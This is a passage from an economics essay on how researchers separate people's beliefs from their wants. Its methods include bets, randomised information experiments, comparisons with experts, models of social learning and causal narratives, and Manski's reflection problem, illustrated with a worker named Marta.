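The supplement also describes ways to avoid asking about beliefs. Experimenters can put everyone in the same situation, with real money at stake. People should then have the same beliefs, so any differences in their choices should reflect their wants. Or researchers can describe a hypothetical choice and state its consequences. For example, they might ask Marta what she would do if the extra hours had no effect on whether she kept her job. Once they have learned what she wants from her answers to enough of these questions, they can use her real choices to infer what she believes.

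This works only if people's answers match what they would choose and they accept the consequences as stated. Marta may agree to suppose that her hours don't matter and still feel uneasy about going home early. In an earlier version of the address, *Economics and Measurement* (2023), Almås and colleagues acknowledge that the framing of hypothetical questions affects the answers and can severely bias them.

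Attanasio, Sancibrián and Ambrosio (2025), in *New measures for richer theories*, stress that researchers need to validate new measures, and that this makes it important to combine them with data on real choices. Comparing people's answers with their choices would expose answers that are mostly noise. It is less useful for detecting answers that mix hopes with beliefs, because hopes also affect choices, so a mixture might predict what people do better than a pure measure of belief would.

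### Offering bets

An economist can use a bet to learn about a person's belief without relying on what the person says. In Kőszegi and Rabin's coin-flip example, a woman's bets showed that she thought a run of heads made tails more likely. The same approach would work for some of Marta's beliefs about her workplace.

Suppose Marta's firm is about to dismiss somebody at a distant branch where she knows nobody and half the staff usually leave on time. An economist offers her a choice between two bets. One pays £20 if the person dismissed usually left on time. The other pays £20 if she draws a red ball from a bag, and the economist varies the share of red balls. Marta prefers the bet on the branch until 80 per cent of the balls are red, then switches to the bag. If £20 is worth the same to her whoever is dismissed, she thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the person dismissed will be someone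 who usually left on time. Her colleague Ines, who knows that the firm doesn't consider what time people leave, switches at 50 per cent.

These choices reveal beliefs, so the claim that choices cannot separate wants from beliefs needs qualifying. In the general argument for that claim, an observer could redescribe what a person expected from every activity, as long as he altered her wants to match. Here the economist has fixed the prize and Marta knows what it is, so he cannot redescribe it as something else. He still has to assume, as Savage did, that the prize is worth the same to her whatever happens. This is easy to accept when the bet is about strangers, but not when it is about her own dismissal, because she would need the money more if she lost her job.

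A bet also requires an outcome that both sides can verify. Marta's decision depends partly on how she would have felt after a year of evenings with friends, and if she takes the hours, nobody will find out. The economist could ask her to bet on how other people feel after cutting their hours, but she may think she is different from them.

People may also change the outcome to win the bet, as the farmer might if his ticket paid when his crop failed. The arts manager's forecasts were rather like bets, since a bad one could embarrass her in front of her superiors. That risk encouraged her to forecast carefully, but it also gave her a reason to make the forecasts come true. Chan and colleagues estimate that when early sales for a show were unusually low, an extra ticket was worth $10.95 more to her than its price. They think she overspent on advertising these shows to bring sales closer to her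 forecasts.

### Giving people new information

A researcher can also try to change a belief and see whether choices change with it. In an information experiment, the researcher gives facts about the consequences of different options to a randomly selected group and withholds them from the rest. Because the selection is random, the two groups should start with similar wants and beliefs, so any later difference between them should come from the information.

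Perez-Truglia and Rubião (2026), in *Is Money Overrated?*, used this method to test whether people give too much weight to income because they overestimate how much it will improve their lives. In April 2026 they recruited 3,002 people in the United States through an online survey platform and analysed 2,775 of them, excluding those who failed a check for automated responses or whose initial beliefs about the average person were extreme.

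Perez-Truglia and Rubião asked respondents how much an unexpected 20 per cent rise in income would change life satisfaction over the next twelve months, on a scale from 0 to 100. To give respondents a sense of the scale, the researchers first told them that getting married is associated with an increase of 4.6 points, and the death of a spouse with a fall of 7.9 points in the following year. On average, respondents expected the extra income to add 6.80 points to their own satisfaction and 5.20 points to the average person's, both more than the increase they had just read for marriage. The average effect is about 1 point in the research that Perez-Truglia and Rubião used as a benchmark.

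Half of the respondents, chosen at random, then saw three screens of evidence. One showed the relationship between income and satisfaction in a large American survey. Another described a study that followed lottery winners for up to 22 years. The last gave reasons why the effect might be small, including that people get used to a higher income and that the income they consider sufficient rises.

| Expected effect of a 20% rise in income, in points | Control group | Informed group |
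|---|---|---|
| On oneself, straight after the information | 6.95 | 4.23 |
| On the average person, straight after | 5.81 | 2.50 |
| On oneself, a month later | 6.38 | 5.39 |
| On the average person, a month later | 5.21 | 4.03 |

The information brought beliefs much closer to the benchmark, though people changed their minds less about themselves than about others. About a third of the effect remained after a month.

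The researchers then asked everyone to choose between pairs of jobs based on their own current or most recent one. The better-paid job in each pair had some disadvantage, such as longer hours. The researchers also asked about a real decision each person was facing. An AI system interviewed the respondent about it and summarised it as a choice between two options. One person was choosing between a career in law and one in the circus, and another was considering whether to put off cancer treatment to avoid losing income. The researchers could identify a clear trade-off and a higher-income option in 1,711 cases.

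Respondents answered on a four-point scale, from definitely choosing the lower-income option to definitely choosing the higher-income one. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the information had no effect.

| What the higher income would cost | Change due to the information | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 20% more working hours | −0.097 | 0.020 |
| 80% longer commute | −0.071 | 0.064 |
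| Two hours less sleep | −0.066 | 0.130 |
| Average of these three | −0.078 | 0.007 |
| Real decision | −0.066 | 0.171 |

The information reduced people's willingness to accept longer hours for more pay by 0.089 standard deviations. All the other estimates are in the same direction, but those for sleep and for real decisions are not statistically significant.

Perez-Truglia and Rubião also asked which option would make respondents more satisfied with their lives. The informed group was less likely to name the job with longer hours and higher pay, and the difference (0.090 points) was almost the same as the difference in choices. This supports the view that the information affected choices by changing what people expected. People in the control group were slightly more likely to choose that job than to say it would make them more satisfied, so satisfaction is probably not all they want from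 a job. Perez-Truglia and Rubião treat satisfaction as one of several things people care about, so it is an outcome, Z, in the terms used here. If it were utility itself, respondents would be mistaken about their own wants rather than about how to satisfy them.

### Why people might expect too much from income

Perez-Truglia and Rubião offer an explanation that they call adaptation neglect. In their model, apart from random shocks, a person's satisfaction is

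Y = α + (1 + θ)βX − θβR

Here α is a constant for each person, X is her income and R is the income she is used to, which gradually catches up with X. The lasting effect of a rise in income is β, but the immediate effect is (1 + θ)β, because R has not yet adjusted.

Suppose a 20 per cent rise adds 1 point in the long run and θ is 3, so that the rise adds 4 points at first. If R closes half the gap each year, the gain falls to 2.5 points after one year and 1.75 after two, and then approaches 1. People remember how they felt just after a raise or a bonus, and they see how delighted their friends are with theirs. Someone who reasons from these early reactions without allowing for adaptation will conclude that the rise is worth 4 points permanently.

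She combines these memories with her prior belief. If her prior estimate was the correct 1 point and she gives it a quarter of the weight, she will expect 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 4 = 3.25 points. Her own memories are better evidence about herself than about people in general. The model therefore predicts, and the survey found, that people overestimate more for themselves than for others, and that evidence about the average person changes their beliefs about others more than their beliefs about themselves.

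But these results do not show that adaptation neglect is the cause. People might also overestimate the effects of money because of what they learned from, for example, advertising or their parents, and they too might revise their beliefs when they saw the evidence. Perez-Truglia and Rubião's model allows for such mistaken priors, though they set them aside when deriving their predictions.

Another difficulty is that the question covers the next twelve months, while the lottery study measured satisfaction between five and 22 years after the win. According to the model, a rise in income has a larger effect at first than later. Someone who expects 4 points over the next year could therefore look mistaken if the lasting effect is only 1, but be partly or wholly right about that year.

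### What the income experiment leaves open

The benchmark is an average for a population, so it cannot show which respondents were mistaken. A parent who is behind on the rent may well gain 7 points from a 20 per cent rise. Perez-Truglia and Rubião can conclude that respondents, on average, overestimated the effect on themselves only by assuming that the benchmark is also right for the average person in their sample. They found the relationship between income and satisfaction in their own survey broadly consistent with that assumption, though the sample was somewhat younger, better educated and further to the left than the American population.

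They estimate that each one-point drop in people's expectations for themselves reduced their willingness to work longer hours for more pay by 0.033 standard deviations. This assumes that the information affected choices only through that belief. But the last screen also mentioned that health, relationships and loneliness may matter more than income. Some respondents may have come to expect more from their free time, which is a change in a different belief. Others may have been reminded of people they care about and given them more weight. Attanasio and colleagues note more generally that a randomised trial measures the overall effect of an intervention, and that researchers need a theory to work out how much of it came through each route.

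The effect on choices is also small. If every further point had the same effect, bringing the average respondent's belief down to the benchmark would reduce willingness to work the longer hours by about 0.19 standard deviations. People may want money for reasons other than life satisfaction, or they may not have fully absorbed what they read. When information has little effect on choices, it is hard to tell whether people already knew it, did not believe it or did not care.

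Most of the choices were hypothetical, and even for the real decisions the main measure was what people said they were inclined to do. By the follow-up survey, 71.5 per cent had decided, and 74.3 per cent of those had done what they earlier said they preferred. The estimated effects on choices a month later were too imprecise to show whether the change had lasted. Perez-Truglia and Rubião also planned to measure how many paid surveys people went on to complete, but dropped this measure because respondents' reports were highly unreliable. The study is a working paper and has not yet been peer reviewed. It gives fairly strong evidence that people's expectations about income respond to information, and weaker evidence that their choices change as a result.

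### Comparing people with experts

Instead of informing people, a researcher can sometimes compare their choices with those of people who already know the facts. Suppose a shop sells a branded headache tablet for £3 and an unbranded one, with the same active ingredient and dose, for £1. Of every 100 ordinary customers, 70 buy the brand, but only 20 of every 100 pharmacists do. If pharmacists want the same things from a tablet as everyone else, then about 50 of the 70 customers buy the brand only because they don't know what pharmacists know. The comparison uses purchases people make with their own money and doesn't require asking them what they believe.

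The comparison also requires much less than Stigler and Becker's assumption that everyone has the same tastes. It requires only that pharmacists and other customers want the same things from headache tablets on average. Even this may be false, because pharmacists may be richer than most customers and care less about saving £2. The comparison would then understate how much ignorance matters. If pharmacists are unusually thrifty, it would overstate the effect of ignorance. The researcher could check by looking at what else pharmacists buy. If they also buy the cheapest batteries, about which they have no special knowledge, thrift probably explains part of the difference.

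If believing in a brand itself helps to relieve pain, the branded tablet would do more for a trusting customer than for a pharmacist, even though the chemistry is the same. A customer who learned the facts would save £2 but might lose some of the relief, so the pharmacist's choice would not show what was best for the customer before she learned them.

The method can go badly wrong when the people compared have different wants, as Marta's workplace shows. Ines knows how the firm cuts staff, and she takes the extra hours too. A researcher who assumed that the two women had the same wants would conclude that Marta would take the hours even without her mistaken belief. In fact she would turn them down, because she cares less about security than Ines does.

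With a structural model, a researcher can instead calculate what the same person would have done if she had been better informed, without needing an expert who shares her tastes. Chan and colleagues did this for the arts manager. They kept her estimated wants, replaced her beliefs about advertising with the true figures, and found that the centre's net revenue would have been 23 per cent higher. But they had used her forecasts to estimate her wants, so if she wrote down what she hoped for instead of what she expected, both the estimate and the calculation will be wrong.

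## How people learn from their group what works

Most people can't run a trial before they leave school, change jobs or eat an unfamiliar root, so they rely on what happened to relatives, neighbours and colleagues, on customs they grew up with, and on other people's explanations of why things happen. These sources shape f-hat, the consequences a person expects. A whole group can therefore share a mistaken expectation, and an outsider who sees only its members' choices may think they share an unusual want.

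### Learning from other people's results

Manski (1993), in *Adolescent Econometricians*, explains why teenagers, like economists, find it hard to work out how much staying in school raises earnings. They can find out what people who stayed on now earn, but not what those people would have earned if they had left, or what those who left would have earned if they had stayed. Since the two groups probably differed to begin with, comparing their earnings can mislead.

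Suppose a town has 100 academically able teenagers and 100 less able ones. Anyone who leaves school early goes on to earn £20,000 a year. Those who stay on earn £30,000 if they are able and £18,000 if they are not. In the last generation, 80 of the able teenagers stayed on but only 20 of the others, because able children tended to enjoy school more. The average income of those who stayed is

(80 × £30,000 + 20 × £18,000) / 100 = £27,600

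A teenager who knows these people's incomes, but not how able they were, will expect to gain £7,600 by staying on. In fact an able teenager would gain £10,000 and a less able one would lose £2,000.

Experience may not correct the mistake. If everyone expects to gain £7,600, and as many from each group stay on as before, the next generation's average will again be £27,600. Manski proves a more general version of this result, and describes the teenagers' expectations as "fulfilled, yet systematically incorrect". If they could see how income depended on ability, more of the most able and fewer of the least able would stay on.

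In a published comment on the paper, Eric Hanushek objected that many of its central results depend on the assumption about who enjoys school. If 50 people from each group had stayed in school, their average income would have been £24,000, the correct average for the whole town. Individual teenagers would still have misjudged their prospects, but they would not have been too optimistic on average.

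When people learn only from those who live nearby, they may instead be too pessimistic. Suppose that people with only primary education earn 2,000, 3,000 or 4,000 pesos a month, in equal numbers, and that people who finished secondary school earn 3,000, 4,000 or 5,000. Secondary school is then worth 1,000 pesos a month on average. Suppose also that everyone who earns more than 3,500 pesos lives in the richer part of town, and everyone else lives in the poorer part. The two groups average 2,500 and 3,000 pesos in the poorer part, and 4,000 and 4,500 in the richer part. A child in either place sees a difference of only 500 pesos, because the poorer part has only the lowest earners among those who finished secondary school, and the richer part has only the highest earners among those who didn't.

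Jensen's *The (Perceived) Returns to Education and the Demand for Schooling* (2010) suggests this may have happened in the Dominican Republic. In 2001 Jensen surveyed 1,500 households in towns and cities to find out what people earned, and interviewed 2,250 boys in the last year of compulsory school. More than 70 per cent of the boys said they learned about earnings mainly from people they knew in their community.

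| Monthly earnings at age 30 to 40, in pesos | Primary school only | Secondary school | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men in the household survey | 3,180 | 4,479 | 1,299 |
| What the boys expected to earn | 3,516 | 3,845 | 329 |
| What the boys thought other men earned | 3,478 | 3,765 | 287 |

The boys expected secondary school to raise their earnings by about 9 per cent, when the measured difference was 41 per cent. Around 42 per cent of them expected no difference. The boys were just as pessimistic about how much school raised other men's earnings, so doubts about their own ability can't have been the main reason for their low estimates.

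Jensen chose half of the schools at random, and interviewers there ended by telling the boys roughly what men with each level of education earned. Four to six months later, the extra earnings these boys expected from secondary school had risen from 322 to 765 pesos, compared with a rise from 336 to 418 at the other schools. Most of the relative change came from boys lowering their estimates of what they would earn if they left school. Over the next four years, the informed boys completed an average of 0.20 more years of school than the others.

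This average hides a large difference between richer and poorer families. In the better-off half of households, the informed boys completed 0.33 more years. In the poorer half the effect was 0.04 years, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, although these boys' expectations had risen by nearly as much. An economist who saw only their attendance might have concluded that they had ignored the information or cared less about money. More likely, their families couldn't afford to keep them at school. (Jensen did not design the experiment to compare the two groups, and advises some caution about the difference.)

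The 41 per cent figure also comes from comparing men who chose to finish school with men who didn't, so it could contain the same error as Manski's example. Jensen found that it fell by about five percentage points when he adjusted for other differences between the men, and rose when he estimated it from how far they had lived from a school as children. In World Bank data for the following years, the return was between 20 and 30 per cent. Even the lowest of these estimates is more than twice what the boys expected. The reason for their pessimism is less certain, since Jensen found only limited support for the idea that segregated neighbourhoods caused it.

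### Following a practice without understanding it

People may know that a thing satisfies a need, as Menger required of a good, without knowing how it works. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich gives the example of bitter manioc, a root that contains compounds that release cyanide. Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash the root, separate the fibre and starch from the liquid, and leave the solids to stand for days before baking them. Boiling alone would remove most of the bitterness and prevent immediate sickness, but a family that ate the root could still be slowly poisoned, and the symptoms might take years to appear. The custom protects people who don't know about cyanide, but a clever cook who trusted her own observations might well abandon it.

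Researchers tested whether a technique can improve in this way without anyone understanding it. They asked students at French universities to make a wheel roll as fast as possible down a one-metre sloping track. The wheel had four spokes, each with a sliding weight. It gathers speed more easily when the weights are close to the axle, and it can get a better start if they are unevenly placed. The students took part in 14 chains of five. Each had five attempts, and everyone after the first in a chain first saw the previous student's last two designs and how well those designs had done. Their pay depended partly on how well the next student did, so they had a reason to pass on good designs.

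The first students' final wheels averaged 123.6 metres an hour, covering the track in about 29 seconds. The fifth students' wheels averaged 145.7 metres an hour, or about 25 seconds. The fastest possible time was about 23 seconds. After their attempts, the students predicted which wheel would win in each of ten pairs. The first students in the chains got 4.6 right on average and the fifth got 4.5, so their understanding had not improved along with the wheels.

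Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It* quotes Olivier Morin, who praised the study but pointed out that imperfect understanding is still understanding. "Learners do not tinker at random," he said, and the students had avoided changes that would obviously have slowed the wheel. This seems right and probably applies to manioc too. People know enough about causes to avoid most bad ideas, but they rely on custom for details they could not have worked out.

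More generally, an idea that several people have kept and passed on is more likely to be true than a new one. *The Economic Epidemiology of Ideas* (McAdams, 2026) models people who form their own impression of whether a new idea is true and keep it if it seems likely enough. Others can then learn it from them. Suppose half of all new ideas are true, and everyone keeps 80 per cent of the true ideas they meet and 40 per cent of the false ones. Then two thirds of the ideas one person keeps are true. If a second person hears those ideas from the first, 80 per cent of the ones the second person keeps are true.

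McAdams finds that this filter works less well when more new ideas circulate, because people's attention is spread more thinly and they scrutinize each idea less. If ideas become easier to produce, people can eventually know less that is true and be worse off. The filter also depends on people judging for themselves. If they all look an idea up on the same web page, the second person's judgment adds nothing to the first's. The filter would not have stopped manioc growers from adopting a dangerous shortcut either, because the food would have seemed fine to everyone who tried it.

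Trusting the group has a cost, which is that useless practices survive along with useful ones. Suppose a recipe has six steps, and everyone who follows all six stays healthy. This shows that the whole recipe works, but it doesn't show which steps are necessary. If leaving out a step saves a cook one unit of effort, and an illness would cost her 100, she should leave it out only if she thinks there is less than a 1 per cent chance that it matters. She may quite reasonably spend her life on a step that does nothing, and teach it to her children. Visitors might take it for a ritual that the family values for its own sake. (The family may also value the neighbours' approval, which is a separate motive.)

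### Shared accounts of what causes what

People also learn explanations from their group, and a false explanation can lead them from accurate facts to a wrong conclusion. Marta's mistaken belief that her managers dismiss people who go home early could have come from the firm's records. Suppose the firm has a busy department and a quiet one, with 100 employees each.

| | Stayed late | Of whom kept their jobs | Left on time | Of whom kept their jobs |
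|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy department | 80 | 72 | 20 | 18 |
| Quiet department | 20 | 12 | 80 | 48 |
| Whole firm | 100 | 84 | 100 | 66 |

Across the firm, 84 per cent of those who stayed late kept their jobs, compared with 66 per cent of those who left on time. But within each department, staying late made no difference. In the busy department 90 per cent of both groups kept their jobs, and in the quiet one 60 per cent did. People who stayed late did better overall because most of them worked in the busy department, which had more overtime and dismissed fewer people.

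The economists Kfir Eliaz and Ran Spiegler use diagrams to describe how people interpret facts like these. Each variable is a point, and an arrow from one to another means that the first directly causes the second. In the version in their 2024 paper, *News Media as Suppliers of Narratives (and Information)*, an outcome y depends on a person's action a and on a state of the world t that she does not control. In the example above, y is keeping one's job, a is staying late or leaving on time, and t is the department. A *causal narrative* is an account of which arrows lead to y. A person who accepts a narrative calculates the chance of y from the records, using only the causes it includes.

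If Marta works in the quiet department, the four possible narratives give her these chances of keeping her job:

| Narrative | Causes of y | Chance she calculates | If she stays late | If she leaves on time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Empowering" | a | p(y given a) | 84% | 66% |
| "Fatalistic" | t | p(y given t) | 60% | 60% |
| "Denial" | neither | p(y) | 75% | 75% |
| True | both | p(y given t and a) | 60% | 60% |

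With the empowering narrative, Marta has a good reason to stay late. A colleague who wanted exactly the same things, and had read the same records, would go home if he thought that only the department mattered, or perhaps ask for a transfer. (The fatalistic narrative gives the right answer here only because hours have no effect at this firm.)

Marta's conclusion also depends on how her colleagues behave. If everyone in the busy department stayed late and everyone in the quiet one left on time, the gap she saw between the two groups would grow from 18 percentage points to 30. If half of each department stayed late, the gap would disappear. In both cases, the managers would still choose whom to dismiss in the same way. A false narrative can change behaviour, which changes the records, so Eliaz and Spiegler look for an equilibrium in which people act on their beliefs and the resulting records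 support those beliefs.

They also assume, as in *A Model of Competing Narratives* (2020), that people prefer narratives that give them hope. In the 2024 model, a monopoly news outlet keeps its audience by making them optimistic about what they can achieve. In the paper's main example, it does this by combining the empowering narrative with news that makes the state of the world look better than it is. If people's preferences vary, the outlet may offer several narratives, and people with the same data may divide into camps with very different beliefs. These are results about a model, and they depend heavily on the assumption about hope. If that assumption is right, wants and beliefs are also harder to separate, because what a person wants to be true helps determine f-hat.

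A narrative can also unite people who want different things. In *False Narratives and Political Mobilization*, Eliaz, Galperti and Spiegler model coalitions whose members differ in which policies they like for their own sake but share a belief about what causes some outcome they all value. To an outsider, such a coalition might look like a group with common tastes.

Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2019), in *Using Models to Persuade*, assume instead that people accept whichever account makes the facts they know most likely. Their main example is an investor considering an entrepreneur whose first two companies failed and whose next three succeeded. The investor initially considers every chance of success from 0 to 1 equally likely. If her chance was the same for all five companies, as it in fact was, he should put the chance that the sixth will succeed at 57 per cent. But the entrepreneur tells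 him that she changed after the second failure, so only the last three companies count. On that account, the chance is 80 per cent.

To choose between the accounts, the investor works out how likely each made the record he has seen:

Constant chance: ∫θ³(1 − θ)² dθ = 1/60, or 1.7%

Chance changed after two failures: ∫(1 − θ)² dθ × ∫θ³ dθ = 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, or 8.3%

The false account fits five times better, so he believes it. The comparison is unfair because the entrepreneur chose the turning point after seeing the results. Random records often contain runs of good or bad luck, and someone who can choose the turning point can usually find a story that fits the record better than the truth does. For this reason, Schwartzstein and Sunderam conclude that false accounts do particularly well when results are largely a matter of chance. More data can make the problem worse, because there are more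 possible turning points to choose from.

There are limits to what a persuader can do with such stories. The better an account explains the facts, the less surprising they are, and unsurprising facts shouldn't change anyone's mind very much. For example, nobody could convince us that a basketball player will be one of the greatest ever by pointing to one successful free throw. Successful free throws would have to be extremely rare to be strong evidence of greatness, and we know they aren't.

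Experiments suggest that people invent stories as well as judge them, whereas Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume that people only judge them. In *Causal Narratives*, Charles and Kendall (2025) found that the narratives they supplied changed participants' decisions in ways that rational theory could not explain. But participants responded very differently from one another, because they were also constructing their own causal models. In an earlier version of the paper (2022), participants studied a set of data and advised later participants, and the narratives they came up with misled both them and the people they advised. When Ambuehl and Thysen (2024) had participants choose between causal interpretations, more preferred complex models than simple ones. That preference would help anyone trying to persuade people with a story that fits the facts only because it has an extra turning point.

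The second part of the wheel experiment shows how an explanation can limit what people later learn. In another 14 chains, students could write the next student a theory of how the wheel worked. Of the 56 students who received a theory, 15 read only about keeping the weights close to the axle, 17 read only about where the wheel's centre of mass should be, 6 read about both, and 18 read about neither. The wheels improved at about the same rate as in the chains without theories.

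But students who had read only about keeping the weights close mostly built balanced wheels, so they rarely saw what an unbalanced one could do. They did better than students without a theory on questions about the distance of the weights, and worse on questions about the centre of mass. Those who had read only about the centre of mass showed the opposite pattern. The groups were small, and the researchers had not planned this comparison. Still, students without a theory who happened to build only balanced wheels had the same gap, which suggests that the gap came from what they had tried.

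### Why a group's mistakes last

If everyone in Marta's department stays late, nobody finds out what happens to a person who goes home. Similarly, people in a neighbourhood where hardly anybody has been to university have little chance to learn what happens to those who go. About 18 per cent of the boys in Jensen's survey did not know or would not say what university graduates earned, perhaps because so few of the boys had met one.

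People may also see too few cases to tell a pattern from chance. Suppose half of the staff at a firm leave on time, and this has no effect on whom the managers dismiss. If an employee has seen the managers dismiss five colleagues, there is still a 19 per cent chance that at least four of them used to leave on time. At a large firm, quite a few people will have seen what looks like good evidence for Marta's theory.

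The problem is worse when results take years to appear. Someone who is wrong about the quickest way to work can find out within a week, but the boys in Jensen's survey were about 14 and were estimating what they would earn at 30 or 40. By the time they found out, most would have found it hard to go back to school. Their experience could help their children, but only if the value of schooling had not changed by then and the children could see what had happened to a fair sample of their parents' generation.

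Discussing the evidence does not always help. *Shared Models in Networks, Organizations, and Groups* considers people who exchange interpretations and adopt whichever one in their network best explains the data, given what they already believed. In many networks, this leaves their beliefs closer to where they started than if each had interpreted the data alone, because someone usually has an explanation that makes the new facts unsurprising, and the others adopt it. In *Sharing models to interpret data*, Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2024) argue that people often disagree because they interpret the same evidence differently. Another year of company-wide figures on hours and dismissals would only make Marta more confident. She would need someone to suggest looking at the departments separately.

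Who talks to whom may affect whether anyone makes that suggestion. *Network structure shapes consensus dynamics through individual decisions* (2026) reports an experiment in which online groups discussed an event. People talked more about its causes in groups where everyone was connected to everyone else than in groups with only local connections. The experiment measured how far people came to share a narrative, not whether the narrative was correct.

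Finally, a group can come to agree because the people who disagree leave. Suppose a firm hires 100 people, half of whom think that long hours protect their jobs. Each year 10 per cent of these believers resign, along with 40 per cent of the doubters, who see no point in the long hours the firm expects. After three years, about 36 believers and 11 doubters are left. A new employee who asks her experienced colleagues will find that more than three quarters of them think long hours protect their jobs, although none of them has changed their mind or learned anything about how the firm chooses whom to dismiss.

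## Telling changed beliefs from changed wants and social rewards

A newcomer to a department where nearly everyone stays late will probably start staying late too. She may now believe, because of her colleagues, that long hours protect her job. But she may also share their taste for the work, want their approval, or have so much to do that she can't leave on time.

To tell these apart, it helps to divide the outcomes of an activity into a, the approval it brings from the rest of the group, and m, everything else the person cares about. From the activities open to her, she chooses the one with the highest

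V(x) = U(m-hat(x), a-hat(x))

where m-hat(x) and a-hat(x) are what she expects. Members of a group may behave alike because they have *shared beliefs*, meaning the same m-hat. They may have *shared wants*, meaning the same U, either because the group changed what they value or because people who already valued the same things joined it. With *social rewards*, the group approves of some activities more than others, and its members care about that approval. With *shared circumstances*, the members face the same options or the same actual consequences because of something outside them, such as a client in California who sends work at five o'clock.

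These explanations make different predictions about what a member of the department will do when something changes.

| Why members stay late | She moves to a department where people leave on time | Her colleagues can't see when she leaves | She learns that long hours don't protect jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared beliefs | Stays late until she learns better | Stays late | Leaves on time |
| Shared wants | Stays late | Stays late | Stays late |
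| Social rewards | Leaves on time once she sees that nobody minds | Leaves on time | Stays late while colleagues still expect it |
| Shared circumstances | Leaves on time if she has less to do there | Stays late | Stays late |

These tests can mislead. A woman who stays late to protect her job has no reason to continue if nobody, including her managers, can see her hours. Moving is a poor test when people choose to move, because those who do may never have liked long hours. New facts about job security can also weaken the social reward, if colleagues approved of long hours only because they thought everyone's job depended on them.

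Approval can also create a want. Postlewaite (2010), in *Social Norms and Preferences*, writes that he would not take a pen from a colleague's desk even if he were certain nobody would catch him, because he would feel bad about himself. He thinks he probably learned this from his mother's approval and disapproval, and that the feeling remained after they stopped. In the table, such a person would look like someone with a shared want, although a social reward produced it.

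Postlewaite distinguishes such "deep preferences" from "reduced form preferences", which rank the immediate options, taking into account where each will lead. Two boys with the same deep preferences may differ over whether to study the Talmud or play baseball, because their communities will later reward these differently. This is roughly the distinction between U and V. He also warns against explaining every custom by a taste for it. Saying that the Amish avoid cars because they prefer to predicts nothing, since we could say the same about any behaviour.

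### Models in which preferences are not fixed

In 2000, George Akerlof and Rachel Kranton proposed a model that adds identity to the utility function. Liu (2026), in *Persistent Mixed Worldviews in the Theory of Chosen Preferences*, describes the model as including the prescriptions that go with social categories. For example, a woman who thinks a good wife does the housework may feel uneasy when her husband does it, even if nobody else knows. We can treat this unease as one more outcome. Since she takes her identity with her, she would probably behave the same way in private or after moving to another town, as would someone who simply liked housework. But she might change her behavior if she came to think that a good wife need not do the housework, while that belief would make no difference to someone who just liked the work.

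Fershtman and Segal (2018), in *Preferences and Social Influence*, instead give each person fixed "core" preferences and a separate set of "behavioral" preferences, which determine what she does. Her behavioural preferences depend on her core preferences and on how the people around her behave. One of their applications is aversion to risk, which we can measure from 0 to 1. Let α be a person's core aversion and β the aversion she shows in her choices, and suppose that two friends each settle halfway between their own α and the other's β. If their core values are 0.2 and 0.8, then

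β₁ = ½(0.2) + ½β₂ and β₂ = ½(0.8) + ½β₁

which gives β₁ = 0.4 and β₂ = 0.6. If the cautious friend later joins people who behave at 0.8, he will return to 0.8 himself, though his core preferences never changed.

A group's behaviour may not settle at an average of its members' core preferences. Suppose each of two people behaves according to β = 0.1 + 0.5α + 0.4β′, where β is the person's behaviour, α is their core aversion and β′ is the other person's behaviour. If both have a core aversion of 0.4, both will behave at 0.5, and an observer will think they are more cautious than they are.

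In Fershtman and Segal's model, people influence each other's choices without providing information or approval. They imagine someone ordering in a restaurant alongside people who know nothing about the dishes, and they expect her choice to differ from the one she would make alone. The model's core preferences can include a concern for future social consequences, so they are not quite the same as wants. The model also assumes that everyone can observe everyone else. To test whether social rewards explain the influence instead, one could hide the diner's order from her companions while letting her see theirs. If she cared only about their approval, their orders should stop affecting hers.

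In *A Theory of Chosen Preferences* (Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues, 2021), people choose how to value things by adopting "worldviews" that shape how they judge their experiences. When someone evaluates the future, her "mindset flexibility" determines how much weight she puts on the worldview she expects to hold later, relative to the one she holds now.

An example from Liu shows how this works, with Marta's options in place of the abstract ones.

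| | Some of each | Overtime every night | Friends every night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value under a career worldview | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| Value under a friendship worldview | 0 | −3 | 1 |

If Marta is halfway between the two worldviews, overtime every night is worth ½(1) + ½(−3) = −1 to her. So is seeing friends every night, and she does some of each. If she committed herself fully to her career, she would work every night and value it at 1. But she has to decide now whether to change, and by her current standards that life is worth −1. With a weight of λ on her current worldview, changing is worth

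(1 − λ) × 1 + λ × (−1) = 1 − 2λ

for each later period. She changes if λ is below ½, and if it is above ½ she goes on doing some of each. Bernheim and colleagues had conjectured that people with inflexible mindsets would end up with a single worldview, and Liu uses this example to show that they may not.

If people do choose their worldviews, new beliefs can lead to new wants. Suppose Marta learns that overtime brings less than she thought. A career worldview would then satisfy her less, so she has less reason to adopt it. An information experiment that changed her choices might therefore have changed her wants, U, as well as her beliefs, f-hat.

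In *Striving for Balance in Economics*, Hoff and Stiglitz (2016) describe an "enculturated actor" whose social surroundings influence preferences, perception and thinking. On this view, joining a group may change what a person wants and what she expects at the same time. Wants and beliefs would still be distinct, but evidence that her beliefs had changed would not show that her wants had stayed the same.

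### The reflection problem

It can be hard to tell from people's behaviour whether members of a group influence one another at all. Each person may respond to the group's average behaviour, which itself includes that person's behaviour. Manski (1991) named this the reflection problem in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*.

Suppose a person's weekly hours of overtime, y, follow the equation

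y = k + bȳ + cx̄ + dx

where x is her monthly debt payments in hundreds of pounds, and ȳ and x̄ are the averages in her department. (This leaves out random variation.) The number b measures how much her colleagues' hours affect hers, and d measures the effect of her own debts. Her colleagues' debts may also affect her directly, perhaps because people with debts talk a lot about losing their jobs, and c measures this. Averaging the equation over the department gives

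ȳ = k + bȳ + (c + d)x̄, so ȳ = [k + (c + d)x̄] / (1 − b)

Putting this back into the first equation gives

y = k/(1 − b) + [(c + bd)/(1 − b)]x̄ + dx

From records of hours and debts, a researcher can learn the constant and the two coefficients in this last equation. But there are four unknowns, k, b, c and d, so many combinations fit. If k = 1, b = ½, c = 0 and d = 1, people copy their colleagues' hours. If k = 2, b = 0, c = 1 and d = 1, they ignore their colleagues' hours and respond to their worries about debt. In both cases

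y = 2 + x̄ + x

and the records look identical. The difference would matter to a firm that persuaded a few employees to go home early. In the first case the others would cut their hours too, and in the second they would not.

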